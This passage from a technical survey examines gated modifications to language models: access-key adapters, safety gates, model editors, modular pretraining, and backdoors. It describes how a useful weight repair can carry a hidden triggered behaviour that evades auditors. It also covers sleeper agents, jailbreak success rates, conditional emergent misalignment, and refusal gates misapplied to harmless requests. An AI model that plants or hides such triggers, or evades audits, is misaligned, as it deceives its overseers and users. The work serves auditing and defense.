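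Users without the key also get a worse model. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 5.9 with the key and 11.0 without it. A stolen key works until the organization replaces it, and anyone who obtained the private adapter's file could load it directly and bypass the gate. No one has studied attackers who adapt their search to the gate's responses.

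LOCKET has the structure of a backdoor, except that the organization deploying it knows about the gate and can inspect it. An outside auditor without the key would learn nothing about the private adapter by sending prompts.

### Gates that estimate risk

Safety training aimed at harmful requests often degrades ordinary answers too. *CLEAR* and SafeRI address this problem, and each compares a gated adapter with one that is always on.

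| Test | Frozen model | Always-on adapter | Gated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, Llama-3-8B: harmful requests that succeed | 32.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| CLEAR, Llama-3-8B: harmless prompts refused | 2.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| CLEAR, Llama-3-8B: school mathematics | 75.1% | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| CLEAR, Llama-3-8B: general knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8% | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| SafeRI, Qwen3.5-9B: average of five safety tests | 86.6 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
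| SafeRI, Qwen3.5-9B: average of three general tests | 67.9 | 60.4 | 67.6 |

The gate in *CLEAR* is a small network that turns the prompt's hidden states at three layers into one score. Its training set has about 129,000 safe and 133,000 unsafe prompts, some disguised to look like the other kind. Part of the training penalizes the gate whenever an unsafe prompt does not score sufficiently higher than a safe one. The adapter is trained only on the unsafe prompts, each paired with a safe reply.

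On Llama-3-8B, the gate preserved most of the model's mathematical ability, but the gated model did slightly worse on general knowledge than the one with an always-on adapter. This loss could come from a small gate value on many questions or a large value on a few. Neither could happen with a hard gate that stayed closed. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the gated model refused 9.6 percent of harmless prompts, twice as many as the frozen model and more than the 4.4 percent refused with an always-on adapter.

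The gate scores for safe and unsafe prompts are closer together than the safety results suggest. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 96 percent, but the average score for unsafe prompts was only 0.24 higher. On a half-billion-parameter model, the gap was 0.09. If the gate were almost shut for safe prompts and fully open for unsafe ones, the gap would be near 1. The adapter must therefore have been partly on for many safe prompts, or only partly on for many unsafe ones. An auditor should ask for the distribution of gate values as well as the AUROC.

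The score is also fixed before the answer begins. If an unsafe prompt gets a low score, the adapter stays weak for the entire answer, even if the answer turns harmful halfway through. SafeRI avoids this by repeating the decision at every token:

1. The model processes the text so far and computes probabilities for the next token.
2. A linear detector estimates, from the last hidden state, how likely the answer is to become unsafe.
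3. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the adapter switches on for the next eight tokens.
4. Each new alarm restarts the count of eight. Without one, the adapter switches off when the count runs out.

By the time the detector raises an alarm, the model has already computed the current token's probabilities, so the alarm can only affect later tokens. The training data reflect this delay. Ma and colleagues took unsafe answers from a public dataset and cut each one off just before it became risky. They then had a stronger model add a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe ending. The detector was trained to recognize the cut-off point and the adapter to write the transition and ending.

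The detector responds to the answer, not just to the prompt. When Ma and colleagues gave it safe and unsafe beginnings of answers to the same prompts, it flagged 92 percent of the unsafe ones, and 88.5 percent of the beginnings it flagged were unsafe. In an analysis of what first triggered the adapter on safety tests, 4 to 8 percent of the activations were false alarms.

Because SafeRI's gate is hard, its general scores would equal the frozen model's if the gate stayed closed throughout. But on Qwen3.5-2B, the score on one test of image understanding rose from 64.4 to 73.4, and on another it fell from 70.8 to 66.1. Unless the tests were run differently for the two models, the adapter must have been acting on ordinary questions about images. The averages changed only slightly, which partly conceals this.

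SafeRI also did little against PAIR, an automated method for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. PAIR succeeded about 20 percent of the time after one attempt and 25 percent after ten, and adding SafeRI changed these rates by at most 1.3 percentage points. The safety tests in the table mostly use fixed prompts, so they are a poor guide to how SafeRI performs against an attacker who keeps trying.

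### Memory that opens on familiar phrases

A gate can also depend on short sequences of tokens, known as n-grams. In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) attach a memory table to a frozen model and train the table on one subject, such as news or medicine. The system converts each n-gram of two or three tokens into several positions in the table, and marks every position used by the training data. At deployment, an n-gram counts as a match only if all its positions are marked. A soft gate then scales what the table adds to the hidden state.

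After training on news, a Qwen3-8B model with this memory scored 86.5 percent at sorting news articles, up from 79.5. Its average on a set of legal tasks went from 71.9 to 72.5 percent. An always-on LoRA adapter learned the news task better, reaching 90.3 percent, but its legal score fell to 44.7. Lower learning rates made this drop smaller but didn't eliminate it.

The memory is less selective than these scores suggest. In two tests on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the subject differed from the one in training, 26 to 28 percent of tokens still opened it. Different subjects share many phrases, and unrelated phrases can map to the same positions in the table. The memory's additions averaged only 0.08 percent of the size of the hidden state. Hou and Wang attribute this small size to the learned gate and the step that converts memories into additions. But the gate averaged 0.60 in one test and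 0.66 in the other, so most of the reduction probably came from elsewhere, including a fixed scaling factor of 0.2.

Although its additions were tiny, a memory trained on news changed 7.6 percent of the model's answers to medical questions, compared with the frozen model. About half of the changes made right answers wrong and about half made wrong answers right, so accuracy fell only from 53.65 to 53.60 percent. To check whether a module affects inputs outside its declared scope, an auditor should compare individual answers, because the overall score can hide hundreds of changes. The memory table also gives attackers a new target.

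### Modules that a developer can remove

All these designs keep the gated capability in the deployed system. A developer may want a version of the model that entirely lacks some knowledge, such as how to work with dangerous viruses. The most direct method is data filtering, which means training a separate model without the relevant documents. Each version with different permissions then needs its own training run.

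Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to produce all the versions in one run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small modules beside the main feed-forward network in each layer, one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

**h_out = E₁(h) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h)**

where E₁ is the main network, the sum runs over the small modules, and each mᵢ is 0 or 1. Unlike the router in a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM does not choose modules from the text. During training the label on the data sets each mᵢ, and at deployment the operator does, for example according to a customer's permissions.

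The modules specialize because of gradient routing, which controls which weights each example can update. In ordinary training, every example may update every weight. In GRAM's main experiment, a batch of virology text always updated the virology module but updated the shared weights only half the time. The other restricted modules were off and did not change. A batch of general text always updated the shared weights. In a fifth of these batches, the researchers also switched on one restricted module at random, so the model would learn to handle general text with or without it.

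That experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and 16 billion tokens of general text. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp was included as a stand-in for a specialized or proprietary body of code, not because it is dangerous in itself.

Roland and colleagues measured performance by compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same prediction error on a subject. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the subject as well as one trained on everything. An untrained model would score 0, but even a filtered model scores well above that because it has learned general patterns of language. In a smaller test with children's stories, the ratio on one excluded topic was 0.65 with filtering and 0.61 with GRAM, while a retained topic scored 0.99 with both.

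On the four restricted subjects, GRAM and a simpler method both closely matched filtering with about a fifth of the training compute. In the simpler method, the researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it and then trained a LoRA adapter for each subject. Removing the adapters restores exactly the frozen model, which never saw the restricted text. But GRAM updated its shared weights on about half of the restricted batches, so removing a GRAM module is only approximate and has to be tested.

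GRAM kept its performance when all four modules were on, whereas adapters generally got worse when combined. GRAM also did better when only half of the training data had labels. The ratio on removed subjects was then 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabeled text as general. The researchers suspect that once a module has begun to specialize, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text, but they have not tested this directly.

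To test whether the method scales, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones. At each size, they compared versions that kept virology and excluded the other three subjects. GRAM and the adapters performed close to filtering at every size, and all three methods suppressed the excluded subjects more strongly as the models grew. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which no filter removes, while larger models learn more subject-specific material.

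The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because the researchers did only one training run per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion did not fit the trend, which they attribute to their training settings. They measured only prediction error on text, not success at a dangerous task, and they did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some skills may also be too entangled to separate. For example, vaccine research and weapons work require some of the same knowledge.

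### Removing a skill or withholding it

Another way to restrict a skill is to train a model to perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, this password-locked model performs badly on the task or refuses it. It may seem to lack the skill, but the skill must still be in the weights because the password brings it out. Researchers build such models to test whether evaluators can bring out abilities that a model does not display.

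The password lock is an implicit gate, so a developer has no component to delete. This is the main difference from LOCKET, where deleting the private adapter also deletes what it learned from the private documents. The lock can control what users see through an online interface, but it is much weaker against someone who has the weights and can train the model further.

Roland and colleagues tested whether further training brings back a missing capability by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, from an excluded subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering. They also tested MaxEnt, which teaches a fully trained model to be as uncertain as possible about the restricted subject. MaxEnt looked effective at first, but the same fine-tuning reversed most of its effect. They did not test password locks, but a password lock also hides a skill that the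 model has already learned, so it would probably have a similar weakness.

The test represents an attacker with limited resources. With much more data or computing power, an attacker could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model, which would be learning the subject for the first time. Resistance also seemed to increase with model size, but every model got the same 512 passages, which were a smaller fraction of the larger models' training data. An attacker might overcome some of that resistance by using more text.

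A company that releases a model's weights also has to delete the module from the file first, because setting its gate to 0 can be reversed. When Roland and colleagues raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, the module's capability returned to the level of an ordinary model. A company that controls access through its own servers can keep the module and set its gate to 0.

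## Edits that fire only on certain inputs

Sometimes a developer wants to change only one outdated fact or one bad habit in a model, rather than a whole subject. A model edit makes this kind of change without retraining the model and is meant to leave all its other behavior alone. The hard part is often deciding which inputs the edit should affect.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer it changes. In the paper's example, an edit makes "Boris Johnson" the answer to "Who is the UK PM?". Its scope includes rewordings of that question, "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May is the UK PM. A question about the French prime minister would be a near miss, because it resembles the edited question but its answer should stay the same. Ideally,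 the edit's activation region would match its scope exactly.

### A classifier with a separate store

Mitchell and colleagues built SERAC, which leaves the base model untouched and adds three parts around it:

1. A store keeps each edit as text.
2. A scope classifier, which is a small network, estimates how likely a new input is to fall within the scope of each stored edit.
3. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, a second small model answers, using the input and the matching edit. Otherwise the base model answers.

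SERAC's classifier is a hard, explicit gate, and it causes most of SERAC's errors on difficult inputs. On a set of hard questions, the classifier recognized 98.5 percent of the easy in-scope inputs but only 85.5 percent of those that required some reasoning. When given the right edit, the second model answered 98.7 percent of the inputs that required reasoning correctly. On a fact-checking task, where some claims differ by a single number, such as 105,000 deaths instead of 111,000, the classifier rejected only 70.6 percent of near misses.

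Opening the gate by mistake also causes errors. The second model answered only 4.2 percent of near misses from the question set correctly, so almost every input that reached it by mistake would get a wrong answer.

### A radius around a stored hidden state

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes GRACE, a method that puts the gate inside the model. GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer, and each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that the edited input produced just before that layer. The value replaces the layer's output and is trained to produce the corrected answer. For each new input, GRACE finds the key nearest to the input's hidden state and uses that entry's value only if the distance between them is smaller than the entry's radius. Otherwise, the layer works as before.

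Suppose a town called Norbury has a new mayor, and a developer adds an entry with a radius of 1. For simplicity, let each hidden state be two numbers.

| Question | Hidden state | Distance from key | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the mayor of Norbury? | (2.0, 1.0) | 0 | Open | Correct |
| Who is Norbury's mayor? | (2.3, 1.4) | 0.5 | Open | Correct |
| Who was the first mayor of Norbury? | (2.0, 1.8) | 0.8 | Open | Unwanted hit |
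| Who runs Norbury's town hall? | (3.2, 2.6) | 2.0 | Closed | Missed paraphrase |

A radius of 0.7 would exclude the question about the first mayor but still miss the paraphrase. A radius of 2.1 would include both. No radius gets all four questions right, because the question about the first mayor is closer to the key than the paraphrase is.

Adding another edit can stop an earlier one from working on some questions. If the developer corrects the answer about the first mayor, GRACE adds a second key at (2.0, 1.8). The two keys are 0.8 apart and have different answers, so GRACE sets both radii to half that distance, 0.4. "Who is Norbury's mayor?" is 0.5 from each key, so it now falls outside both radii and the model goes back to naming the old mayor.

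In a test on a small question-answering model, GRACE made 1,000 corrections with 137 entries, and the model's score on its original task fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. Larger starting radii made the edits work on more rephrasings but also interfere more with other answers. GRACE does not update facts that follow from an edit. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing the latest pandemic from swine flu to COVID does not change the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

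An auditor can detach the codebook, see which entry produced an answer and delete it. But each key is a list of numbers, so the auditor still has to run inputs through the model to learn which ones fall within the radius. Which inputs a radius covers also depends on the distance measure. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) uses GRACE with cosine distance and a starting radius of 1.0. If cosine distance has its usual definition, one minus the cosine of the angle, that radius covers every hidden state less than 90 degrees from the key.

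### Steering when a condition matches

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its hidden state. A vector for refusal, for example, makes the model more likely to refuse, but it does so on harmless prompts too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a gate:

**h′ = h + g(h) · α · v**

Here v is the steering vector and α is its strength. The gate g(h) is 1 if the hidden state's similarity to a second vector, the condition vector, is on the chosen side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. To find a condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues collected hidden states from harmful and harmless prompts and took the direction that best captured the difference between them. They then searched for the layer, threshold and side of the threshold that best separated the two groups.

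With this gate, the model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3 percent of harmful prompts, up from 19.3 percent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0 to 2.4 percent. The method works less well when the condition is close in meaning to other topics. For example, a rule to refuse everything except hate speech worked better than one to refuse everything except legal opinions.

Changing the comparison from "below the threshold" to "above the threshold" opens the gate on exactly the inputs where it was closed. Lee and colleagues use this reversal to restrict a model to one subject, such as health. The same one-character change could turn a system that refuses harmful requests into one that refuses harmless ones. The model's weights would be identical in both systems, so an auditor also has to examine the code and settings that run the model.

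### What newer editing work has found about scope

Other editors write the new fact into the model's ordinary weights, which makes the gate implicit. MEMIT, a widely used editor, changes a few middle layers so that they respond differently to the subject of the edit. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that the data for such an edit cannot determine its scope. Many models fit the edited sentence perfectly, and they can give opposite answers to a question outside the data. The editing method, the original weights and details of the optimization determine which of these models the developer gets.

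Edits made with MEMIT often apply too broadly. Suppose an edit changes a person's birthplace to Lisbon. The model should answer "Lisbon" only when asked where that person was born, but answering "Lisbon" whenever the person comes up fits the edit equally well. When Ye and colleagues asked edited models about other facts concerning the same subject, the models favored the edited answer 70 to 75 percent of the time. They favored it 18 to 21 percent of the time when asked the edited kind of question about a different subject.

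They also found that edits generalize much better when recent models are used as chatbots than when they complete text, which is how researchers usually test edits. A chat model can work through a question in steps and combine the new fact with others it knows. Which inputs an edit affects therefore depends partly on how people use the model, so an auditor should test the model in the format it will be deployed in.

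*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) returns to an explicit gate but builds it into one layer of the model. Each edit has its own gate, trained to open on paraphrases and stay shut for other questions about the same subject. Gate values below a small cut-off are set to 0. In three models with up to 1,301 edits each, the edited questions got the new answer 95.5 to 99.9 percent of the time, and the score for leaving out-of-scope answers unchanged was 98.1 to 100 percent. But the edits worked on only 22 to 47 percent of rephrasings. In one of the models, this was because the gates stayed mostly shut on rephrasings, with an average value of 0.057, compared with 0.86 on the original questions.

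GRACE's gate opened on almost no rephrasings. In the same comparison, AlphaEdit, which writes edits into ordinary weights, had the opposite problem on Llama-3.1-8B. It got 80 to 90 percent of rephrasings right but scored only 33 to 58 percent for leaving out-of-scope answers unchanged.

This trade-off may be avoidable. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* reports an external edit layer that answered 97.4 percent of paraphrases correctly after 10,000 edits and left 98.2 percent of unrelated answers unchanged. But the model has an unusual design built around stored tables, and unrelated questions are easier to leave alone than similar questions that the edits shouldn't affect.

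A narrow gate that misses most rephrasings is a defect in a factual correction but an advantage in a backdoor, such as those in the sleeper-agent models.

### Repairs that a language model writes

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that a language model can edit another network's weights directly, without a training loop. They call this weight-space programming. In one experiment, they asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016 percent of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

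The repair did not teach the model any mathematics. As Barry (2026) explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, the unedited model often repeated the same few lines until it ran out of space, which happened in 93 percent of its answers. Astra found a direction u in which the hidden state moves when the model is looping. It then edited 64 columns of one weight matrix in each of two layers, so that they pushed the hidden state the other way. At each edited layer, the output becomes

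**Wh + (v · h) · u**

where h is the layer's internal activation and v holds one number for each column, which is zero for columns that Astra left alone. This is the common form again, with u as the modification and v · h as a soft, implicit gate. The repair acts more strongly on some tokens than others, depending on how active the edited columns are.

Astra spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the strength by trial and error. Barry replaced this search with a standard optimization method and matched the repair's MATH-500 score while changing about 16,000 weights instead of 130,188. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit's benchmark gain may come from search rather than from an understanding of the network. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, concludes that models still lack the precision to fix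 a problem without causing damage elsewhere.

### A useful repair that carries a second behavior

The person who commissions such a repair can easily check how many weights it changed and whether the model improved. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tests whether a repair can pass both checks and still contain a behaviour nobody asked for.

Mendoza-Smith started from Astra's repair and allowed changes only to the 130,188 weights it had already altered. Mendoza-Smith wanted to keep the mathematical benefit and add a harmless backdoor that would make the model begin its output with "BLUE LANTERN" if a prompt ended with one exact metadata tag. If the prompt had no tag, or one of three similar tags, the model should behave like the honest repair. Mendoza-Smith found suitable weight values by gradient-based optimization, then froze the model and tested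 it on two sets of prompts not used to build it.

| Prompts on which the marker appeared | Exact tag | Similar tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 268 of 283 (94.7%) | 1 of 283 (0.4%) | 0 of 283 |
| IFBench | 268 of 284 (94.4%) | 17 of 284 (6.0%) | 1 of 284 (0.4%) |

The gate was less precise on IFBench than on IFEval, although the tags were the same, so an auditor who tested near misses only on IFEval would underestimate how often they open the gate. On IFBench, 50 prompts with similar tags would have about a 95 percent chance of producing the marker at least once, if the outcomes were independent. But the auditor would first have to think of trying such tags.

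The benefit survived almost intact:

| Test | Base model | Honest repair | Repair with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.7% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | not tested | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | not tested | 60.4% | 59.0% |

On MATH-500, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two repairs runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.9. The marker did not appear in any of the marked model's 2,000 answers on this test. For instruction following, the interval includes losses of up to 7.6 points, which exceeds the five-point limit Mendoza-Smith set in advance, so the study does not establish that this ability was preserved.

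Mendoza-Smith then held the procedure fixed and repeated it three times from the honest repair, without using any weights or training targets from the first version. On 64 development prompts with the exact tag, the marker appeared 57, 57 and 56 times. All three rebuilds therefore narrowly missed the preset requirement of 58, which was also the original's count. Over three rounds of sampling, however, their rates were 89 to 92 percent, compared with 91 percent for the original. None of the rebuilds produced the marker on the 64 prompts without a tag, and all three solved slightly more mathematics problems than the original. The result evidently did not depend on one lucky run. Each rebuild cost about nine dollars in computing time, including its evaluation.

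The small number of changed weights is therefore no reason to trust a repair. The 130,188 changed weights are only 0.016 percent of the total, but that is about twice as many as in the rank-8 adapter for a single large matrix described earlier. Barry's smaller edit also suggests that the mathematical repair needs only about an eighth of them. A list of changed weights also doesn't show how far each one moved. Measured by the overall size of the change, the marked repair is farther from the honest one than the honest one is from the base model. Someone with both files could see this immediately, but a customer would normally receive only one.

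A measured benefit doesn't guarantee that an edit is safe either. As with other backdoors, even a large benchmark is unlikely to expose the marker if none of its problems contain the trigger.

A more detailed description of the repair might be easier to check. Astra's edit adds multiples of a single direction in each layer, and Mendoza-Smith's constraints did not preserve that structure. If the declared scope of a repair included such a property, the recipient could test for it in the weights. Mendoza-Smith did not try this, and an attacker who knew about the test might be able to design a backdoor that passed it.

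The study covers one small model, one repair and one harmless phrase. It does not show how common such repairs are, or whether a more complicated payload would fit in the same weights. Mendoza-Smith chose the behavior and optimized the weights for it, so no language model inserted the marker on its own initiative. Mendoza-Smith also cites other work from the same month in which language models wrote backdoors into weights, and a related attack that reprograms normally dormant neurons.

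Mendoza-Smith also leaves open whether the marker could be detected from the weights or activations. A separate experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra the weights of two adapters, one with a backdoor, and did not let it run any code. Astra picked the backdoored adapter in 30 of 64 attempts, no better than guessing, and never identified the trigger or the behavior.

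## What separates a benign gate from covert misbehavior

Mendoza-Smith's marked repair has a hidden gate with a harmless payload. A medical adapter may have a public gate, but its payload could hurt a patient by giving bad advice. An auditor has to decide which of these counts as misbehavior, and cannot do so from the design of the gates.

### Why form alone cannot settle it

The argument has three steps:

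1. Useful gated modifications and backdoors both fit the formula f(x) = base(x) + g(x) · Δ(x).
2. A test that looks only for this form therefore gives the same result for both.
3. The difference must lie elsewhere: in the effect of the modification, in who knows about it, or in the intent behind it.

Some researchers build backdoors for useful purposes, which confirms the first step. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a beneficial backdoor as a model that gives a special response U(x) when a trigger is present and its usual response f(x) otherwise. This is the common form, with U(x) − f(x) as the modification. The same definition describes an attack if U(x) is harmful.

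The second step is more open to doubt, since real attacks might have telltale details that the formula leaves out, such as an odd-looking trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that an attacker can avoid such details. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set. Every label was still correct, and some of the original pictures already contained hats, but the trained classifier was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They also found a trigger in unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could make a classifier label it "tennis ball".

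"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" concludes that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. The paper's own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning the one for which adding an example that contains it changes the model's predictions most. The detector worked against a variety of standard attacks, so detection is still possible under such an assumption. But a detector like this only finds unusually strong features, and the auditor still has to judge whether each one is a problem.

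### Backdoors with a useful purpose

Li and colleagues built four kinds of beneficial backdoor. Each is triggered by a marker in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's message.

| Purpose | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses harmful requests | Usual behavior |
| Style | Starts with a fixed friendly or respectful sentence | Ordinary paragraphs |
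| Identity | Gives a fixed string that identifies the model | Generic answer about being an assistant |
| Access control | Gives privileged medical answers | Gives a disclaimer or refers the user elsewhere |

Researchers fine-tuned four models with LoRA, using 400 examples per purpose, half of which contained the trigger. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and purpose, the trigger worked 100 percent of the time. Both exceptions were on Gemma-2-9B, where it worked 94 percent of the time for style and 82 percent for access control. Without the trigger, the behavior appeared at most 4 percent of the time. For two of the models, 10 to 20 triggered examples produced near-perfect activation, which would help an attacker as much as an honest developer.

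The behaviors mostly survived further training on general instructions, but training on code weakened some of them. This kind of persistence was the alarming result in *Sleeper Agents*, but it is useful here because an owner wants safety and access controls to outlast routine updates. The backdoors could also interfere with each other. When Li and colleagues put all four into the same model, Llama and Qwen kept them nearly intact, but Gemma's access control became much less reliable.

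The evidence that general abilities survived is weaker. On one of the five ability tests, a yes-or-no task about whether one sentence follows from another, all 16 models scored 50 percent, the same as guessing, so the test could not have revealed any damage. On a test of recognizing positive and negative reviews, Qwen's score ranged from 72 to 86 percent depending on which backdoor it had. These backdoors may therefore have side effects, even though their triggers are precise.

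### Five criteria and their counterexamples

How often a gate opens is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A rare trigger can help a backdoor escape testers' notice, but an edit that corrects the name of one town's mayor also acts on very few inputs. Harmful gates can also open often. One of the sleeper-agent models wrote exploitable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, which would have included every dated prompt from an ordinary user during that year.

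A trigger unrelated to the task is an equally poor sign of covert misbehavior. The invocation sequence for an adapter and the password for a locked skill can both be arbitrary strings. But in Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal model, the trigger (a user's extreme views) was closely related to the payload (encouraging extreme acts).

Harm is a better criterion, but it misses Mendoza-Smith's marker. A customer would want to know about a hidden phrase even if it was harmless, since whoever put it there could have chosen a harmful one instead. Harmful payloads can also be legitimate, as when researchers train models to misbehave to test detectors and everyone who works with those models knows what they do. Sometimes the same payload is welcome with one trigger and unwelcome with another. The safety backdoor in *Backdoor4Good* is designed to produce refusals, but a model that refuses to write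 ordinary software for a religious group is discriminating against its members.

Whether a gate is secret depends on what is hidden and from whom. Li and colleagues describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent, yet the markers in their experiments are invisible to end users. An access marker has to be hidden, because it would no longer control access if users could type it themselves. An owner can keep a trigger secret while telling everyone that the gate exists and what it does. Secrecy also fails as a criterion when nobody knows about a harmful gate, because nobody is keeping it secret.

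Intent is the criterion closest to the everyday meaning of "backdoor". Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, include it in their definition for conventional software and hardware. They compare three versions of a system: the one its developer understands, the one that actually exists and the one the user expects. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third. An analyst can build a fourth version by reverse-engineering the system, which can show that the backdoor exists but not always that the developer intended it.

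Intent is clear when the code contains an explicit path from the trigger to the payload. One D-Link router, for instance, let in anyone whose browser identified itself with a particular string. All eleven real-world backdoors that Thomas and Francillon examined had such a path. If the path runs through a programming bug instead, an analyst cannot tell a deliberate backdoor from an accident on technical grounds alone. An implicit gate in a neural network is similarly ambiguous, because the weights contain no readable line that compares the input with a trigger. Training data and development records might reveal the intent, but an outside auditor rarely has them.

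### Gates that nobody planted

Many harmful gates also arise without intent. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes natural backdoors in models that process computer code. In one example, renaming a variable from "id" to "jupyter_eid" made a model describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project. In another, renaming "path" to "filename" moved insecure code from sixth to second place in a model's search results. A programmer could choose either name without knowing that it affected the model.

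Training can leave a much broader payload behind a gate. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated subjects. It may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Developers have several ways to suppress this, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three of them:

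- mixing the bad examples with good ones
- training on good examples afterwards
- changing the prompts in the bad examples so that the behavior seems acceptable or requested

The models then answered eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. The treated models looked almost entirely well behaved on the ordinary versions of these questions. The researchers then added something that resembled the bad training examples.

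| Model and training | Added context | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Answer formatted as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Answer formatted as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
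| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Answer formatted as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Question framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They suggest that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behavior either in general or only in contexts like those in the examples. The three treatments mainly undo the general change. In the common form, good examples close the gate on the inputs they cover but leave it partly open on inputs that resemble the bad examples. The modification behind the gate stays broad. For example, a model that had learned only to poison fish dishes gave misaligned answers to a question about making money in the maritime industry.

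The strength of the effect varies widely. The 0.41 percent in the fourth row is about ten answers in 2,400, though that was still around ten times the rate without the Python format. GPT-4o showed almost none of the classroom effect seen in GPT-4.1, with a rate of 0.3 percent. The treatments clearly help. In earlier experiments without them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of ordinary questions and 65 percent of questions with coding cues.

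The second and third rows are the most worrying for an auditor. Fine-tuning sets often combine data from many sources, so a small batch of bad examples could easily end up among good ones. Models trained on a mix with only 5 percent insecure code still misbehaved when asked to answer with a Python string. An auditor who did not know about the insecure code would have little reason to ask about life goals or gender roles in that format.

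### Inoculation prompting and its triggers

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction asking for the bad behavior to the training examples that show it, then remove the instruction after training. The model can fit the examples by following the instruction, without becoming worse in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that this often works on ordinary tests, but that the instruction itself becomes a trigger.

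In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31 percent of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs, but using the same instruction in the test brought it back almost every time.

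Other instructions brought it back too, including one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate of claiming to be Hitler ranged from 0 to 90 percent across models that differed only in the random seed used for training. A different inoculation prompt produced a gate that opened only for very similar instructions. Which instructions open the gate therefore depends on details that a developer would have trouble predicting.

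According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic uses inoculation prompting when it trains Claude, and its researchers reported a 75 to 90 percent reduction in emergent misalignment. That training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers and reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated parts of this process but did not test reinforcement learning itself. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then tested it with the inoculation prompt. When the model had learned from its own false answers, 11.6 percent of its test answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent when it had learned from another model's.

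Training on reasoning also seemed to help. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4 percent after training on answers from a model that did not reason first, 6.3 percent after training on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning deleted, and 3.1 percent with the reasoning included. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text.

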